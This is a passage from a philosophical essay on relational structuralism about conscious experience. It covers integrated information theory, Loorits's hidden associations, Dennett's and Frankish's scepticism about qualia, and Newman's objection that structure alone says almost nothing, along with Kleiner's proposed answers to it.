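Grasso and colleagues explain the flow of time in nearly the same way, attributing the difference between feeling extended and feeling fleeting to a difference in wiring. If the connections in the row run in only one direction, the cause of CDE concerns D and E, while its effect concerns C and D. The group no longer points to itself, and this is supposed to be why each moment feels as if it is slipping into the past.

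This is an attempt to derive how something feels from how it is organised, and it leads to predictions. Damage to the visual cortex can leave a person with a blind patch, and the theory implies that it should also warp the experienced space around the patch, because the remaining regions now connect differently. Researchers are testing this in a project involving supporters of rival theories. But a positive result would show that experienced space depends on connections in the brain, which many relational structuralists would readily accept.

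Space is also the easiest case for any structural view. We notice that one region of the visual field lies inside another, and Chalmers's simplified description of experience used two numbers for position. Intrinsicalists have always argued from colours and pains rather than space.

### Colour as a placeholder

Grasso and colleagues conjecture that each colour corresponds to a "kernel", a small cause-effect structure that arises from a tightly interconnected group of neurons. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* calls the kernel "just a placeholder", because attending to redness reveals no parts and so gives no clue to what the kernel contains.

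Tononi's group therefore plan to work in the opposite direction for colour. They would first identify the neurons, compute the kernels, and look for a feature of the kernels that reproduces people's similarity ratings. That feature would be their best guess at the hidden structure of colour experience. This approach risks circularity, because kernels are complicated and could be compared in many ways, so finding one way that fits existing ratings would be weak evidence. A better test would be to fix the feature using some hues and then predict the ratings for others, much as Brouwer and Heeger left out one hue at a time.

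Even if the prediction succeeded, the claim about redness would still rest on an analogy with space. With space, people can check the proposed structure against what they notice, but with colour they can't. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) acknowledges that introspection is a starting point that "can only go so far". Supporters of the theory therefore have to reject full revelation, even though they rely on introspection for the five features they start from. These positions are consistent, because introspection could be reliable about the general form of experience and still miss the details of red. But someone who trusts introspection when it seems to show that every experience is unified will want to know why they shouldn't trust it when it seems to show that redness is simple.

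### Loorits's hidden associations

Loorits (2014), in *Structural qualia*, also argued that redness has hidden parts, but identified them with unconscious associations. Loorits accepted that science describes only structure and held that consciousness is only structure too, in effect rejecting premise 3 of the structure-and-dynamics argument.

The proposal builds on work by the neuroscientists Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who suggested that a cluster of perhaps 100 to 1,000 neurons stands for each aspect of experience, such as a colour or a direction of movement. When activity in the cluster for red passes a threshold, the person becomes conscious of red. Activity also rises slightly in the many clusters connected to it, which stand for things that the person, or the person's ancestors, encountered along with red. None of these clusters reaches the threshold, so the person can't report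 any single association, but their combined activity is enough to influence the parts of the brain that plan behaviour. The person notices something rich and specific, can't make out its components, and takes it to be simple.

Loorits supports this with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A low note on a guitar at first sounds like a single quality. After listening to its overtones (the fainter, higher notes that sound along with it) one at a time, people can hear them in the original note and can tell that they give it its guitar-like sound. Loorits predicts that brain stimulation could one day do the same for colour by raising some of the hidden associations above the threshold, so that people would understand why red looks as it does. If every such attempt failed for some quality, that would count against the theory.

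The guitar example is good evidence that a quality can seem simple when it isn't. It is weaker evidence that qualities are nothing but structure, because each overtone has a sound of its own. Loorits replies that the components have no felt quality until they become conscious. That may be so, but then the exercise can't show how parts without felt quality produce a whole that has one, because the parts already have felt qualities by the time people notice them.

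### A concession at second hand

Loorits apparently came to doubt that the proposal solves the hard problem, the problem of why there is anything it is like to be conscious. Closer To Truth's *Loorits's Structural Realism* cites writings from 2023 in which Musser described meeting Loorits and being surprised that Loorits "had gone off the idea". According to Musser, Loorits now thought that qualia might well have a hidden relational structure, but that a hard problem remains because we seem to experience them without being aware of their relational parts.

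The website cites Musser's book *Putting Ourselves Back in the Equation* and a magazine article. The extract from the book in Nautilus doesn't include the concession. It presents Loorits as an advocate of the relational view, and the remark that qualia "still elude scientific description" as long as they feel intrinsic is Musser's own. So the evidence that Loorits changed course is a report of a conversation. The change probably came after Loorits's doctoral dissertation, *Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains* (2019), which defended the original view that qualia are fully structural.

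In a later essay, published in the collection *True Colors, Time After Time* (edited by Carruth, Haanila and colleagues, 2024), Loorits imagines that Jackson's Mary has developed a complete theory of human behaviour. Mary can explain why people insist that no structural description captures the redness they experience. She does not have to decide whether they are right, because her theory is only about what people do and say.

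Loorits's concession limits what the hidden parts of redness can explain, without withdrawing the claim that they exist, and it seems right. If people have no access to the components of an experience, that explains why they don't notice any components, but not why they notice a vivid quality instead of nothing at all. The brain contains plenty of complex structure that people can't access, such as whatever controls their balance, and most of it doesn't look or feel like anything. Tononi's group will face the same difficulty if they ever find the kernel for red.

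### A creature with only one colour

These views differ from relational structuralism most clearly in the case of a creature that can have only one colour experience. Everything it sees is the same red, and it cannot see or imagine any other colour, not even grey.

Relational structuralists cannot define this creature's red by its resemblance to other colours the creature sees, because it sees no others. They could say that the creature's experience has very little character, perhaps only what comes from comparisons with sounds and smells, in which case the creature does not see what people call red. Or they could define red by its place among all possible colours, including those the creature will never see.

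According to integrated information theory, red looks the same to the creature as to a human being if seeing it gives both the same kernel. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* does hold that a structure can exist only if the system could have had others, whether or not it ever does. But in the theory, redness does not consist in its differences from those alternatives, so Tononi's group side with the intrinsicalists on this case.

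On Loorits's 2014 account, a quality is made up of associations that are active in the brain during the experience, so in that sense its structure is internal to the experience. But which associations are active depends on the past. People associate red with some things and not others, whereas this creature has never encountered anything that wasn't red. Its red would probably have different associations and so look different from ours, although links with warmth or hunger might still make the experience rich.

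### The Rosetta Stone problem

Someone who computed the complete cause-effect structure of a bat's brain would have an enormous list of distinctions and overlaps, but would still have to work out what it is like to be the bat. To translate the mathematical description into felt qualities, we need something like the Rosetta Stone, which helped scholars learn to read Egyptian hieroglyphs because it carries the same decree in Greek. This "Rosetta Stone" problem resembles Chalmers's dilemma about naming the dimensions of experience.

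Researchers could build a dictionary for humans by recording which structures occur when people report seeing red, but it would only pair structures with experiences. Critics say that any identity between experiences and physical structures will be "brute", meaning that nothing explains why a given structure goes with a given experience.

Tononi's group reply that their identity isn't brute because they built the translation in from the start. They did not discover a structure in the brain and then wonder what it felt like. They described experience first, as a structure of distinctions and relations, and then defined causal counterparts for each. (They also think that giving each quality an inner structure answers Newman's objection.)

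The reply is somewhat convincing for space, where both sides of the translation use words such as "include" and "overlap", but those words may not mean the same thing on both sides. A committee can include a subcommittee, and two committees can overlap in a third, yet nobody thinks committees feel extended. Tononi's group can answer that only causes and effects within a unified system count. The argument then rests mostly on the original decision to translate features of experience into features of causation, and the details about spots won't persuade anyone who doubts that decision.

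The reply is not yet available for colour, because nobody has described redness as a structure of distinctions and relations that could be translated. If similarity ratings help to supply that description, the resulting dictionary will cover the qualities that people can rate, and anyone applying it to a bat's experience will have to extrapolate.

### Two computers running one program

If integrated information theory is right, what a system experiences depends on how its physical parts affect one another. Grasso and colleagues predict that a change in this causal structure should change an experience even when activity and behaviour stay comparable. On this view, two computers could run the same program and differ in what they experience, or in whether they experience anything.

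The same artificial neural network can run on two kinds of machine. One has a separate circuit for each artificial neuron, with wires between the circuits wherever the program specifies a connection. The other has only a few circuits, which calculate each neuron's value in turn and store the results in memory. Both produce the same values for the same inputs, so their representational geometries are identical. But their parts affect one another in very different ways, so according to the theory they have different cause-effect structures.

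On Loorits's 2014 account, the two machines might well be alike, because the program would set up the same network of associations in both. Tononi's group would need to examine the hardware and know which pieces of it to treat as units. The units could be transistors, circuits or whole chips, and *Integrated information theory* points out that the theory's results depend on how we divide a system into components.

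## Whether giving up intrinsic qualia leaves structure or nothing

Tononi's group deny that redness is simple, and relational structuralists deny that it is intrinsic, but both accept that redness exists. Some philosophers think this middle position is unstable.

*Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988) lists four features that philosophers traditionally give to qualia. Qualia are traditionally ineffable (nobody can fully describe them to someone else), intrinsic, private (nobody can compare one person's with another's) and directly known to the person who has them. Dennett accepted that conscious experiences have properties, but argued that none is special in the way qualia are supposed to be. He concluded that it would be better to say there are no qualia than to keep correcting the traditional idea.

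### Two coffee tasters

In one of Dennett's thought experiments, Chase and Sanborn taste coffee for Maxwell House to make sure its flavour never changes. Both loved the coffee when they started, and six years later neither likes it. Chase says the coffee still tastes the same to him, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds, so the coffee no longer tastes as it did.

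If a taste is separate from people's reactions to it, either man could be wrong about whether the taste has changed for him. The taste may have drifted too slowly for Chase to notice, and Sanborn may misremember the old flavour, just as adults misremember how big their school desks were. Tests could help in extreme cases. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he sipped a few minutes ago, nobody should trust his memory of one from six years ago. But his behaviour depends on both the taste and his reaction, so behavioural tests can't tell a small change in one from a small change in the other.

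Physiology might not show whether a taste or the memory of it has changed either. Dennett imagines that surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and that Chase adapts until he performs on every test as he did before. Physiologists then discover that the adaptation happened where his brain compares new tastes with remembered ones. Neither Chase nor the physiologists can tell whether sugar still tastes salty and his memories have changed to match, or whether the comparison happens before the taste arises and sugar tastes sweet again.

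If the taste is separate from Chase's reactions, he doesn't know it well enough to say whether it has changed. His wife suggests that disliking an experience changes the experience. If she is right, Chase can be sure the taste has changed, because he is sure his reaction has. But the taste then consists partly in how he reacts, so it is no longer intrinsic. Dennett thinks the everyday notion of taste confuses these two ideas, and that people never had to choose between them before.

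This is a good argument against the claim that people can always tell whether their qualia have changed, but it doesn't show that tastes aren't intrinsic. Chase's problem is with memory, and someone can see how long a line is without remembering whether yesterday's line was longer. Dennett asks what the point is of claiming to know how things are now if nothing follows about whether Chase or Sanborn is right. But something does follow about the present, such as that one cup of coffee is more bitter than another.

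The wife's suggestion is not relational structuralism either, because it relates the taste to Chase's likes and dislikes instead of to other tastes. A structuralist could settle whether the taste has changed by comparing Chase's past and present similarity ratings. If he rated the similarities among thirty drinks in his first week and gives the same ratings today, the coffee still has its old place among them and so, for a structuralist, its old taste, however much he now dislikes it. This assumes that his likes and dislikes don't affect his similarity ratings. If his ratings also stayed the same after the surgery and adaptation, the physiologists' two stories would describe the same taste. Intrinsicalists will object that all the tastes might have changed together.

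### Classic, diet and zero qualia

Dennett also considered a milder definition from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, on which qualia are the qualitative or phenomenal features that make experiences resemble and differ from one another. He replied that this depends on what "phenomenal" means. He could tell by introspection that some of his visual states were alike in making him think about going to bed, and he asked whether that counted as a phenomenal similarity. Structuralists can reasonably answer that the relevant similarities are those that place a colour among other colours, and that thoughts of bed don't help anyone tell orange from red.

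So whether anything is left without intrinsic qualia depends on how phenomenal character is defined. If it is intrinsic by definition, and experiences have no intrinsic qualities, then they have no phenomenal character. If the term refers to whatever makes experiences alike or different, relational structuralists can say what that is. Shoemaker's wording, however, suggests that the features come first and explain the similarities, as intrinsicalists believe. Structuralists would have to add that having such a feature just is being similar to other experiences in the relevant ways.

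Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, argues that the milder kind of definition doesn't work. He distinguishes three kinds of qualia. "Classic" qualia are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective, "diet" qualia are supposed to be real feels without those features, and "zero" qualia are whatever properties of experiences lead people to believe in classic qualia. Diet qualia must be more than zero qualia, because seeming to have something isn't the same as having it, just as a conjuror who seems to move objects by willpower doesn't have psychic powers. But Frankish can't find anything for a "feel" to be without the three classic features. He concludes that people who believe in diet qualia have to return to classic qualia or settle for zero qualia.

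In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Frankish defends illusionism, the view that phenomenal properties seem to exist but do not. On this view, when someone looks at an orange, their visual system enters a complicated physical state. Introspection gives them a partial and distorted view of that state and represents it as a simple feel. Illusionists must explain how this happens without assuming that the introspective representation itself has a feel.

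One of Frankish's arguments for illusionism is that if we can fully explain why people believe in something, such as UFOs, without supposing that it exists, their belief gives us no reason to think it does. He applies this to phenomenal properties conceived as non-physical, since even many people who believe in such properties agree that we can explain everything anyone says about experience without them. The argument has little force against structuralists who locate quality spaces in the brain, because we probably have to mention how people's visual states are related to explain why they judge orange closer to red than to blue.

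### Whether structuralism is a diet view

Relational structuralism looks like a "diet qualia" view, because it holds that phenomenal character is real but not intrinsic. Rosenthal thinks we can map phenomenal character by testing what people can tell apart, which makes it neither private nor ineffable.

The best reply to Frankish is that a place in a quality space is neither a classic quale nor a zero quale. Honeybees can tell colours apart, so they presumably have inner states with places in a quality space, but they have no beliefs about whether their experiences are ineffable. Conversely, a drug might convince someone that an experience had an indescribable quality even if it had no stable similarities to their other experiences. Because a state can have a place in a quality space without disposing anyone to believe in qualia, and vice versa, the structuralist's notion is distinct from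 that of a zero quale. Frankish himself expects the sensory states that underlie the illusion of qualia to encode positions in a quality space.

Frankish would still deny that having a position amounts to having a feel, since he thinks real phenomenal properties would need some "genuinely 'feely' aspect". Structuralists can ask what "feely" means. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, complains that philosophers define "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" in terms of one another. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, call a concept of consciousness inscrutable if it blocks any informative explanation in other terms. If "feely" expresses an inscrutable concept, no structural explanation could satisfy Frankish, but only because of the concept he has chosen.

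This works well for Rosenthal, who needs only facts about what people can tell apart, but it is harder for structuralists who take felt resemblance for granted. Frankish can ask them what "felt" adds to being disposed to judge two colours alike. If it adds an intrinsic feel, they have only moved the intrinsic quality from the colours to the relation between them. If it adds nothing, intrinsicalists will say that structuralists have stopped talking about experience. Structuralists could reply, in the spirit of Lyre's proposal, that a resemblance is felt when a separate mechanism makes the states conscious. That is probably their best option, but they would then need another theory to explain why there is any feeling at all.

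### Bitterness, life and élan vital

Even if everyone agreed that experiences have places in quality spaces but no intrinsic qualities, they could still disagree about whether phenomenal character exists. Scientists have faced a similar choice when they learned that they were wrong about what a word described and had to decide whether to keep using it.

"Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms. Dennett's example is phenol-thio-urea, which tastes very bitter to about three quarters of people and of nothing to the rest. Selective breeding could in principle make it tasteless to everyone without changing the substance. Its bitterness is therefore a relation to tasters, but that is no reason to stop calling things bitter. Frankish points out that scientists similarly went on calling objects coloured after they discovered that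 colours depend on minds.

Biologists dropped élan vital, the force that was supposed to make things alive. Dennett remarks that they could have kept the name and used it for DNA, but that this would have been foolish. In *The end of qualia*, Balconi, Cardella and colleagues (2026) suggest that qualia may be abandoned like phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once supposed to give off. In their view, people come across red apples and sour lemons but never qualia, which philosophers added only after separating the mind from the world.

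Biologists gave up élan vital but kept the word "life". People could point to living things before they had a theory of them, whereas élan vital was part of a theory about what made them alive. When people stop believing in a feature they associated with a word, the word is more likely to survive if they can pick out examples without relying on that feature, and if what remains serves most of the purposes they used the word for. By this standard, qualia in Dennett's sense resemble élan vital, while phenomenal character resembles life if we introduce it through examples such as the look of a ripe orange.

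Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, accuses illusionists of building a dubious property into the definition of consciousness and then denying that consciousness exists because nothing has that property. Such arguments are sometimes fair. In one of the paper's examples, ghosts must be immaterial and nothing is immaterial, so there are no ghosts. But Schwitzgebel prefers to define phenomenal consciousness by example, as the most obvious feature that vivid emotions, dreams and sensory experiences share and that the release of growth hormone lacks.

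In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to critics, Frankish accepts that the examples share a feature, but says it might be only that they dispose us to believe in phenomenal properties. He is right that the definition allows this. But it also allows that the shared feature is having intrinsic qualities, so it doesn't establish structuralism. In *Defining consciousness and denying its existence* (2025), Kammerer goes further and argues that such definitions seem innocent but still express an implicitly loaded concept. He concludes that illusionists should deny that phenomenal consciousness exists rather than redefine it.

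Whether ordinary people's concept is loaded in this way is partly an empirical question. Mandik observes that few people outside philosophy departments look inward and judge that their experiences have inexplicable properties. Frankish replies that most people readily make that judgement after a few standard examples and thought experiments. But if people need prompting to believe that experience has such properties, they could probably give up the belief and still be talking about the same thing. This slightly favours structuralists over illusionists in the dispute about the word.

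Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, distinguish denying that an entity exists from giving up talk about it. Frankish rejects phenomenal properties but expects people to go on talking about how things feel. He compares this to saying that King Lear's anguish was heart-breaking, although nobody on stage was in anguish.

### A machine that tastes wine

Structuralists and illusionists both reject intrinsic qualities and think introspection misleads people into believing in them. Clark says orange only seems self-contained, and Dennett notes that a ten-dollar bill likewise seems to have value in itself, although its value depends on others' willingness to accept it.

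Structuralists and illusionists both have to explain why qualities seem intrinsic. This looks easier for structuralists, who only have to say that introspection leaves out a colour's relations, whereas illusionists say it also represents a feel that isn't there. But leaving out the relations may not explain why the colour looks vivid, the problem that apparently troubled Loorits.

The differences are clearer with a machine. Dennett imagined a computer with chemical sensors that analyses wines and prints descriptions such as "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot". Many people feel sure that, however accurate it became, it would never have what they have when they taste wine. Suppose the distances between its internal states for different wines exactly match a human taster's similarity ratings.

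Structuralists who treat such distances as relations of mental quality can say that the machine's states have the same taste qualities as the human's. Rosenthal thinks that mental qualities can occur unconsciously, so the machine could have them without being conscious of them. Dennett (1991), in *Lovely and Suspect Qualities*, praised Rosenthal for separating mental quality from consciousness. If the machine also had whatever makes states conscious, wine would taste to it as it does to the human.

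Frankish would ask how the machine represents its own states. He describes a conscious subject, very roughly, as a system that produces appropriate introspective representations of its mental activity and uses them to modulate that activity. He discusses a robot imagined by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, which has a simplified model of its own attention. When the robot attends to an apple, it reports that its mental possession of the apple is an inner essence with no physically describable properties. A wine-tasting machine with introspective mechanisms like ours would wrongly represent itself as having phenomenal character. But Frankish thinks human tasters make the same mistake, so the machine would not lack anything they have.

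If the machine did have such mechanisms, structuralists and illusionists might disagree mostly about words. Structuralists would say the machine was right to think it had taste qualities and wrong only to think they were intrinsic, while illusionists would say it had no such qualities. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, notes that some views concede so much to illusionism that whether they count as realist becomes a merely verbal question.

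The disagreement is substantive if the machine has the right distances between its states but doesn't represent those states to itself. A structuralist who also accepts global workspace theory could say that the machine tastes the wine if it makes the information widely available to its other processes. Frankish would deny that the machine is a conscious subject, however closely its map of wines matches a person's.

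## Newman's objection that structure alone says almost nothing

The distances between the wine-tasting machine's internal states had the same pattern as a person's similarity ratings. Suppose instead that its makers had said only that *some* relation among its states, without specifying which, has the same structure as human taste. The mathematician Max Newman showed that a claim like this has almost no content.

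Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this knowledge to what a blind man could be told about a picture. He objected that any collection of things has any structure we like, "provided there are the right number of them". So if Russell was right, we know only how many things are in the unperceived world.

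### Any four states form a ring

Newman defines two systems as having the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners are. The relations can be of different kinds. For example, if each of four people knows just two of the others, we can draw them as four dots on a circle and join neighbouring dots with lines. Acquaintance among the people then has the same structure as being joined by a line.

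Red, yellow, green and blue also form such a ring if each hue is related to its two neighbours on the colour circle. A washing machine might have four states: filling, washing, rinsing and spinning. If we match each state with a different hue, in any order, and call two states neighbours whenever their hues are neighbours, the states form the same ring as the hues.

The general theorem is proved the same way. If a collection has as many members as a given structure, we can pair the members of one with the members of the other and copy the relation across. This also works for infinite collections of the same size, and for numerical distances as well as simple neighbourhood. For example, we could copy the invented colour ratings from the dissimilarity matrix onto the stages of the washing machine's cycle, so that filling was 40 units from washing and 68 from spinning.

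Four states can form a ring in three ways, depending on which state is opposite filling.

| Opposite filling | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinsing | Filling | Washing | Rinsing | Spinning |
| Washing | Filling | Rinsing | Washing | Spinning |
| Spinning | Filling | Washing | Spinning | Rinsing |

Four states can be assigned to four hues in 24 ways. Turning or flipping a ring doesn't change which states are neighbours, so each ring appears eight times among the 24, which leaves three distinct rings. For eight hues, the number Brouwer and Heeger used in their scanner, there are 2,520.

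The claim that some relation gives these states the structure of colour space is therefore true of almost anything with enough states. Chalmers sees the same danger in describing experiences by their positions along unnamed dimensions. If every way of assigning numbers to experiences counts as a dimension, almost any set of experiences will fit the description.

Kleiner and Ludwig point out that such a loose standard even leads to contradictions. Mathematicians can give any set of colours a discrete structure, which roughly means that each colour stands apart from all the others, but they can also give the same set a structure that is not discrete. If a structure belongs to experience whenever someone can define it on a set of experiences, then colour experience both is and isn't discrete.

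This is especially awkward for relational structuralists. Intrinsicalists can say that colour experiences differ from the states of a washing machine because of what each colour is like. Relational structuralists hold that the pattern is all there is to colour, so if the washing machine has the pattern too, they need some other way to explain the difference.

### Animals and language models

With human beings, we usually avoid the problem without noticing. Someone can hold up an orange, a tomato and a lime and say, "I mean the way these two look more alike than those two." Listeners know which relation the speaker means because they have similar experiences and know how to use the words.

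Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, argues that the problem is worst where this kind of pointing fails. As Wittgenstein observed, "That is called sepia" helps only a listener who already understands that the speaker is explaining a colour word. Bats have no language in which to share such an explanation, and Kleiner holds that language models don't use language as we do. A theorist describing their experiences can therefore only specify a structure abstractly.

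Kleiner's main example is integrated information theory, which faces the "Rosetta Stone" problem of translating structures into felt qualities. Suppose the theory assigns a certain structure to a bat. If this means only that some relation among the bat's felt qualities has that structure, the claim will be true whatever it is like to be a bat, as long as the bat has the right number of qualities.

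Kleiner's argument needs a qualification, because we can specify relations in other systems without sharing a language with them. Experimenters can measure how often a honeybee confuses two lights, and compare GPT-4's colour ratings with people's. Nobody invented these relations to fit the colour circle. But a bee might distinguish colours without experiencing them, and a language model might rate orange close to red because people have written that they look alike. In that case, its ratings would be evidence about human experiences rather than any of its own. So the difficulty is to specify a relation that we have reason to think the system *experiences*.

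### Naming felt similarity

Newman himself proposed a repair. He thought Russell had to admit that we directly know at least one relation between unperceived events. He called it "causal proximity", which roughly means happening near each other in space and time. Structuralists about experience can likewise name felt similarity as their relation. This rules out the washing machine, because the stages of a wash don't feel similar to anyone.

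To answer Newman's objection, a structuralist has to specify that the relation between the members of the structure is felt, as well as that the members are experiences. A toothache, a hum, an itch and the smell of coffee are all experiences, but Newman's theorem lets us arrange them in a ring as easily as the stages of a wash cycle.

Structuralists can solve the problem by specifying that the relation is felt similarity, but knowing what felt similarity is takes more than knowledge of structure. Newman warned that once Russell had allowed one piece of non-structural knowledge, people could ask why there shouldn't be others. Intrinsicalists can ask structuralists the same question. If we know what felt similarity is by experiencing it, perhaps we know what redness is in the same way. Structuralists can reasonably appeal to simplicity, answering that they need the relation to describe experience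 at all and that once they have it they don't need redness as well. But they can no longer reject intrinsic redness just because it isn't structural.

### Allowing only natural relations

Another reply is to allow only natural relations and exclude artificially constructed ones. Carnap took this approach, and Chalmers endorses it, according to Kleiner. In *Phenomenal Structuralism*, Chalmers suggests that dimensions of experience might have to correspond to "natural or fundamental aspects of phenomenology".

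Newman had considered a similar proposal, to allow only real relations and exclude "fictitious" ones. He called a relation fictitious if there is nothing more to it than a list of the things it relates. He thought the restriction would not help. If we name four events α, a, β and γ, then being "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation between them, and similar tricks will produce any structure we want. Russell would then have had to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world.

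Naturalness is a more respectable notion than importance, but it doesn't solve the problem alone. Being denoted by letters of different alphabets is a poor candidate for a natural relation, and physicists seem to have good reasons for describing particles by mass rather than by letter. However, a washing machine fills, washes, rinses and spins, then fills again for the next load. Coming next in a causal process is as natural a relation as most, and it arranges these four states in a ring. Requiring a natural relation therefore picks out one of the three rings in the table, but the machine still has the same structure as the four hues.

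So the relation has to be both natural and felt, as Chalmers's wording implies. This again brings in something non-structural, because all three rings in the table have the same structure, and so structure can't make one of them more natural than the others.

Kleiner also objects that scientists' views about what is natural change over time. A deeper objection is that even a natural relation, in the mathematician's sense, is a set of pairs, and we would still have to explain what in the experience corresponds to it.

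### Anchoring structure in space and time

Russell replied to Newman in a letter of 24 April 1928, conceding that what he had written about structure was "either false or trivial" and that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. He explained that he had always assumed perceived and unperceived events belong to one continuous space-time. He also thought that we can perceive events overlapping in space-time, and so know at least one relation directly.

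Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, doubts that Russell was conceding much. Russell remarked in the letter that knowing the number of things in the world is not quite trivial if the number is finite. Landini thinks he meant "not finite". Finitely many events can form a well-ordering (such as first, second, third and so on) in only one pattern, but infinitely many can do so in several. Russell had assumed infinitely many events, so their number would not settle their order. Landini admits that the typed letter shows no sign of a missing "not". Even if Russell did mean this, it doesn't answer Newman, because for each possible pattern there is still bound to be some relation that produces it.

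Lyre adapts Russell's reply to the brain. Sense organs turn light, pressure and chemicals into the same kind of electrical signal, so the brain seems to receive only a structure and no information about what produced it. But if someone taps your arm in one place and then another, two different nerve fibres become active one after the other, so the separation and order of the taps carry over into the brain. Lyre adds that the senses overlap, since a black surface in the sun both looks black and feels hot. He thinks such overlaps extend the anchoring to signals that are not themselves spatial or temporal.

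This may explain how the brain can represent the outside world, but as Kleiner points out, what a scientific claim about the structure of experience means is a different question. Anchoring helps answer that question only for relations that are themselves spatial or temporal. Orange resembles red without being near it or coming after it. Feeling heat where one sees black might link the colour to a place, but it doesn't identify which relation between colours is resemblance in hue. The order of the stages in a wash is also temporal, so anchoring doesn't exclude the washing machine either. Russell's appeal to what we can perceive shows that he, too, relied on more than structure.

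### Requiring something felt that changes with the structure

Kleiner tries to solve the problem without naming any particular relation. For every relation in a structure, Kleiner requires a felt property that holds between qualities, such as the felt similarity of two shades, and that is preserved by exactly those changes that preserve the relation. Without the condition about changes, the felt property might have nothing to do with the relation. Requiring both to link the same number of qualities would help only a little, because many different relations link two.

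Kleiner and Ludwig had already proposed this requirement, for other reasons, as their test for a structure *of* experience. They call any quality or felt feature of an experience an aspect, and a change from one experience to another a variation. A mathematical structure passes the test if it meets two conditions:

1. Its members are aspects of experiences.
2. For each of its relations, there is an aspect that a variation removes exactly when the variation breaks the relation.

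In one example involving a reference chip and two others, the left chip looks less like the reference than the right one does. If the two chips swap colours, this is no longer so. But if two new colours replace the old ones and the left chip is still less similar to the reference, the felt comparison stays the same even though both colours have changed.

The definition excludes jumbled versions of the colour circle. Suppose someone arranges the hues in a ring in the order red, green, yellow, blue. For this ring to be a structure of experience, people would have to feel something whenever they saw two neighbouring hues together, and not feel it when they saw red with yellow or green with blue. There doesn't seem to be any such feeling.

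The definition also gives a definite meaning to a claim about a bat's experience, without requiring anyone to point to a quality they share with the bat. It doesn't help us find out whether the claim is true, because for that we would have to know which felt features come and go as the bat's experience changes.

Kleiner thinks this solution challenges Chalmers's conclusion that Newman's problem means a structural description of the world must start from something beyond logic. But the definition mentions phenomenal properties, which are not part of logic, and it also needs some limit on what counts as one. If "being one of the pairs red–green, green–yellow, yellow–blue or blue–red" were a phenomenal property, exactly the same changes would preserve it and the jumbled ring, so the ring would pass the test. Kleiner can rightly reply that nobody feels this property, but that reply relies on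 our knowing which properties people feel, much as the simpler reply relied on our knowing what felt similarity is.

### When symmetries leave the structure open

Kleiner has a different worry about the proposal, which is that very different structures can have the same automorphisms, or symmetries. These are the mappings of a structure onto itself that preserve all its relations.

Suppose we rank three greys from lightest to darkest as pale, medium, charcoal. The only way to reassign the greys without changing the ranking is to leave each one where it is, so the ranking has only this trivial symmetry. The same is true of the jumbled ranking medium, pale, charcoal, so someone who knew only the symmetries of the two rankings couldn't tell them apart. This could matter for colour, because the colour solid is lopsided and may have few symmetries.

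Kleiner suggests that more advanced mathematics might help, for instance by using the symmetries of parts of a structure. He also argues that a relation with only the trivial symmetry can't have a matching felt property, so nobody can make a legitimate structural claim about it. This seems too strong, because it would exclude any ranking, without ties, of a few shades by their similarity to a reference shade. Kleiner and Ludwig used such rankings to illustrate their definition.

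A better response is to apply the definition to one pair at a time. When someone sees a pale grey on the left and a medium grey on the right, the left one looks lighter. If the greys swap places, the left one looks darker. The felt comparison follows the correct ranking rather than the jumbled one, even though the two rankings have the same symmetries. So the worry applies to attempts to recover a structure from its symmetries alone, but probably not to the definition itself.

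### Moving the structure inside the experience

In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Tononi's group answer Newman differently. They agree that if the qualities of experience differ only in their relations to one another, the resulting structure may be too easy to satisfy. They therefore ground these relations in the internal structure of each experience, which they say gives quality spaces a "non-arbitrary foundation".

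But the theorem applies to the parts of an experience as much as to whole experiences, so placing the structure within an experience doesn't make it any harder to satisfy. If redness were a structure of twenty parts, any twenty things would have that structure under some relation.

Tononi's group can give a better answer, because their structures consist of causes and effects within a unified system. Twenty pebbles don't affect one another in the required way, whatever relation we define on them. This answer is close to Newman's own repair, since it specifies that the relation is causal. It therefore goes beyond bare structure, even though the group's slogan is that all quality is structure.

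### Whether the objection supports intrinsic natures

Some philosophers think the objection shows that experiences, or things in general, must have intrinsic natures. William Seager (2006, quoted by Kleiner) wrote that an intrinsic nature is "exactly what is required to avoid Newman's problem". In *Panpsychism and Structural Realism*, Brüntrup (2011) argues that relations remain undetermined unless something qualitative about the things they relate makes those relations what they are, and he takes this to support panpsychism.

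Brüntrup supports this with an example from the philosopher Peter Unger. In one world, particles move through empty space. In another, matter fills all of space except for tiny bubbles, which move exactly as the particles do in the first. A structural description would be the same for both worlds, so it seems to miss an enormous difference between them.

The example is a good reason to doubt that structure is everything, but Newman's argument shows only that a description has to specify which relation it is about. It can do that without mentioning any quality of the things related. Two bricks, for instance, can be a metre apart whatever either is like in itself. Newman's own repair added a relation but no intrinsic qualities.

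Brüntrup's reasoning applies better to felt similarity than to distance, because how alike orange and red look seems to depend on what orange and red are like. But what they are like might itself be relational, like Tuesday's place between Monday and Wednesday. So the objection counts against anyone who thinks experience is pure structure, but relational structuralists who take felt similarity as basic can accept it.

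Seager and Brüntrup also need a further argument to get from what structural descriptions leave out to what exists. A description can fit many relations even if the things it describes have definite relations of their own.

### What a match can still show

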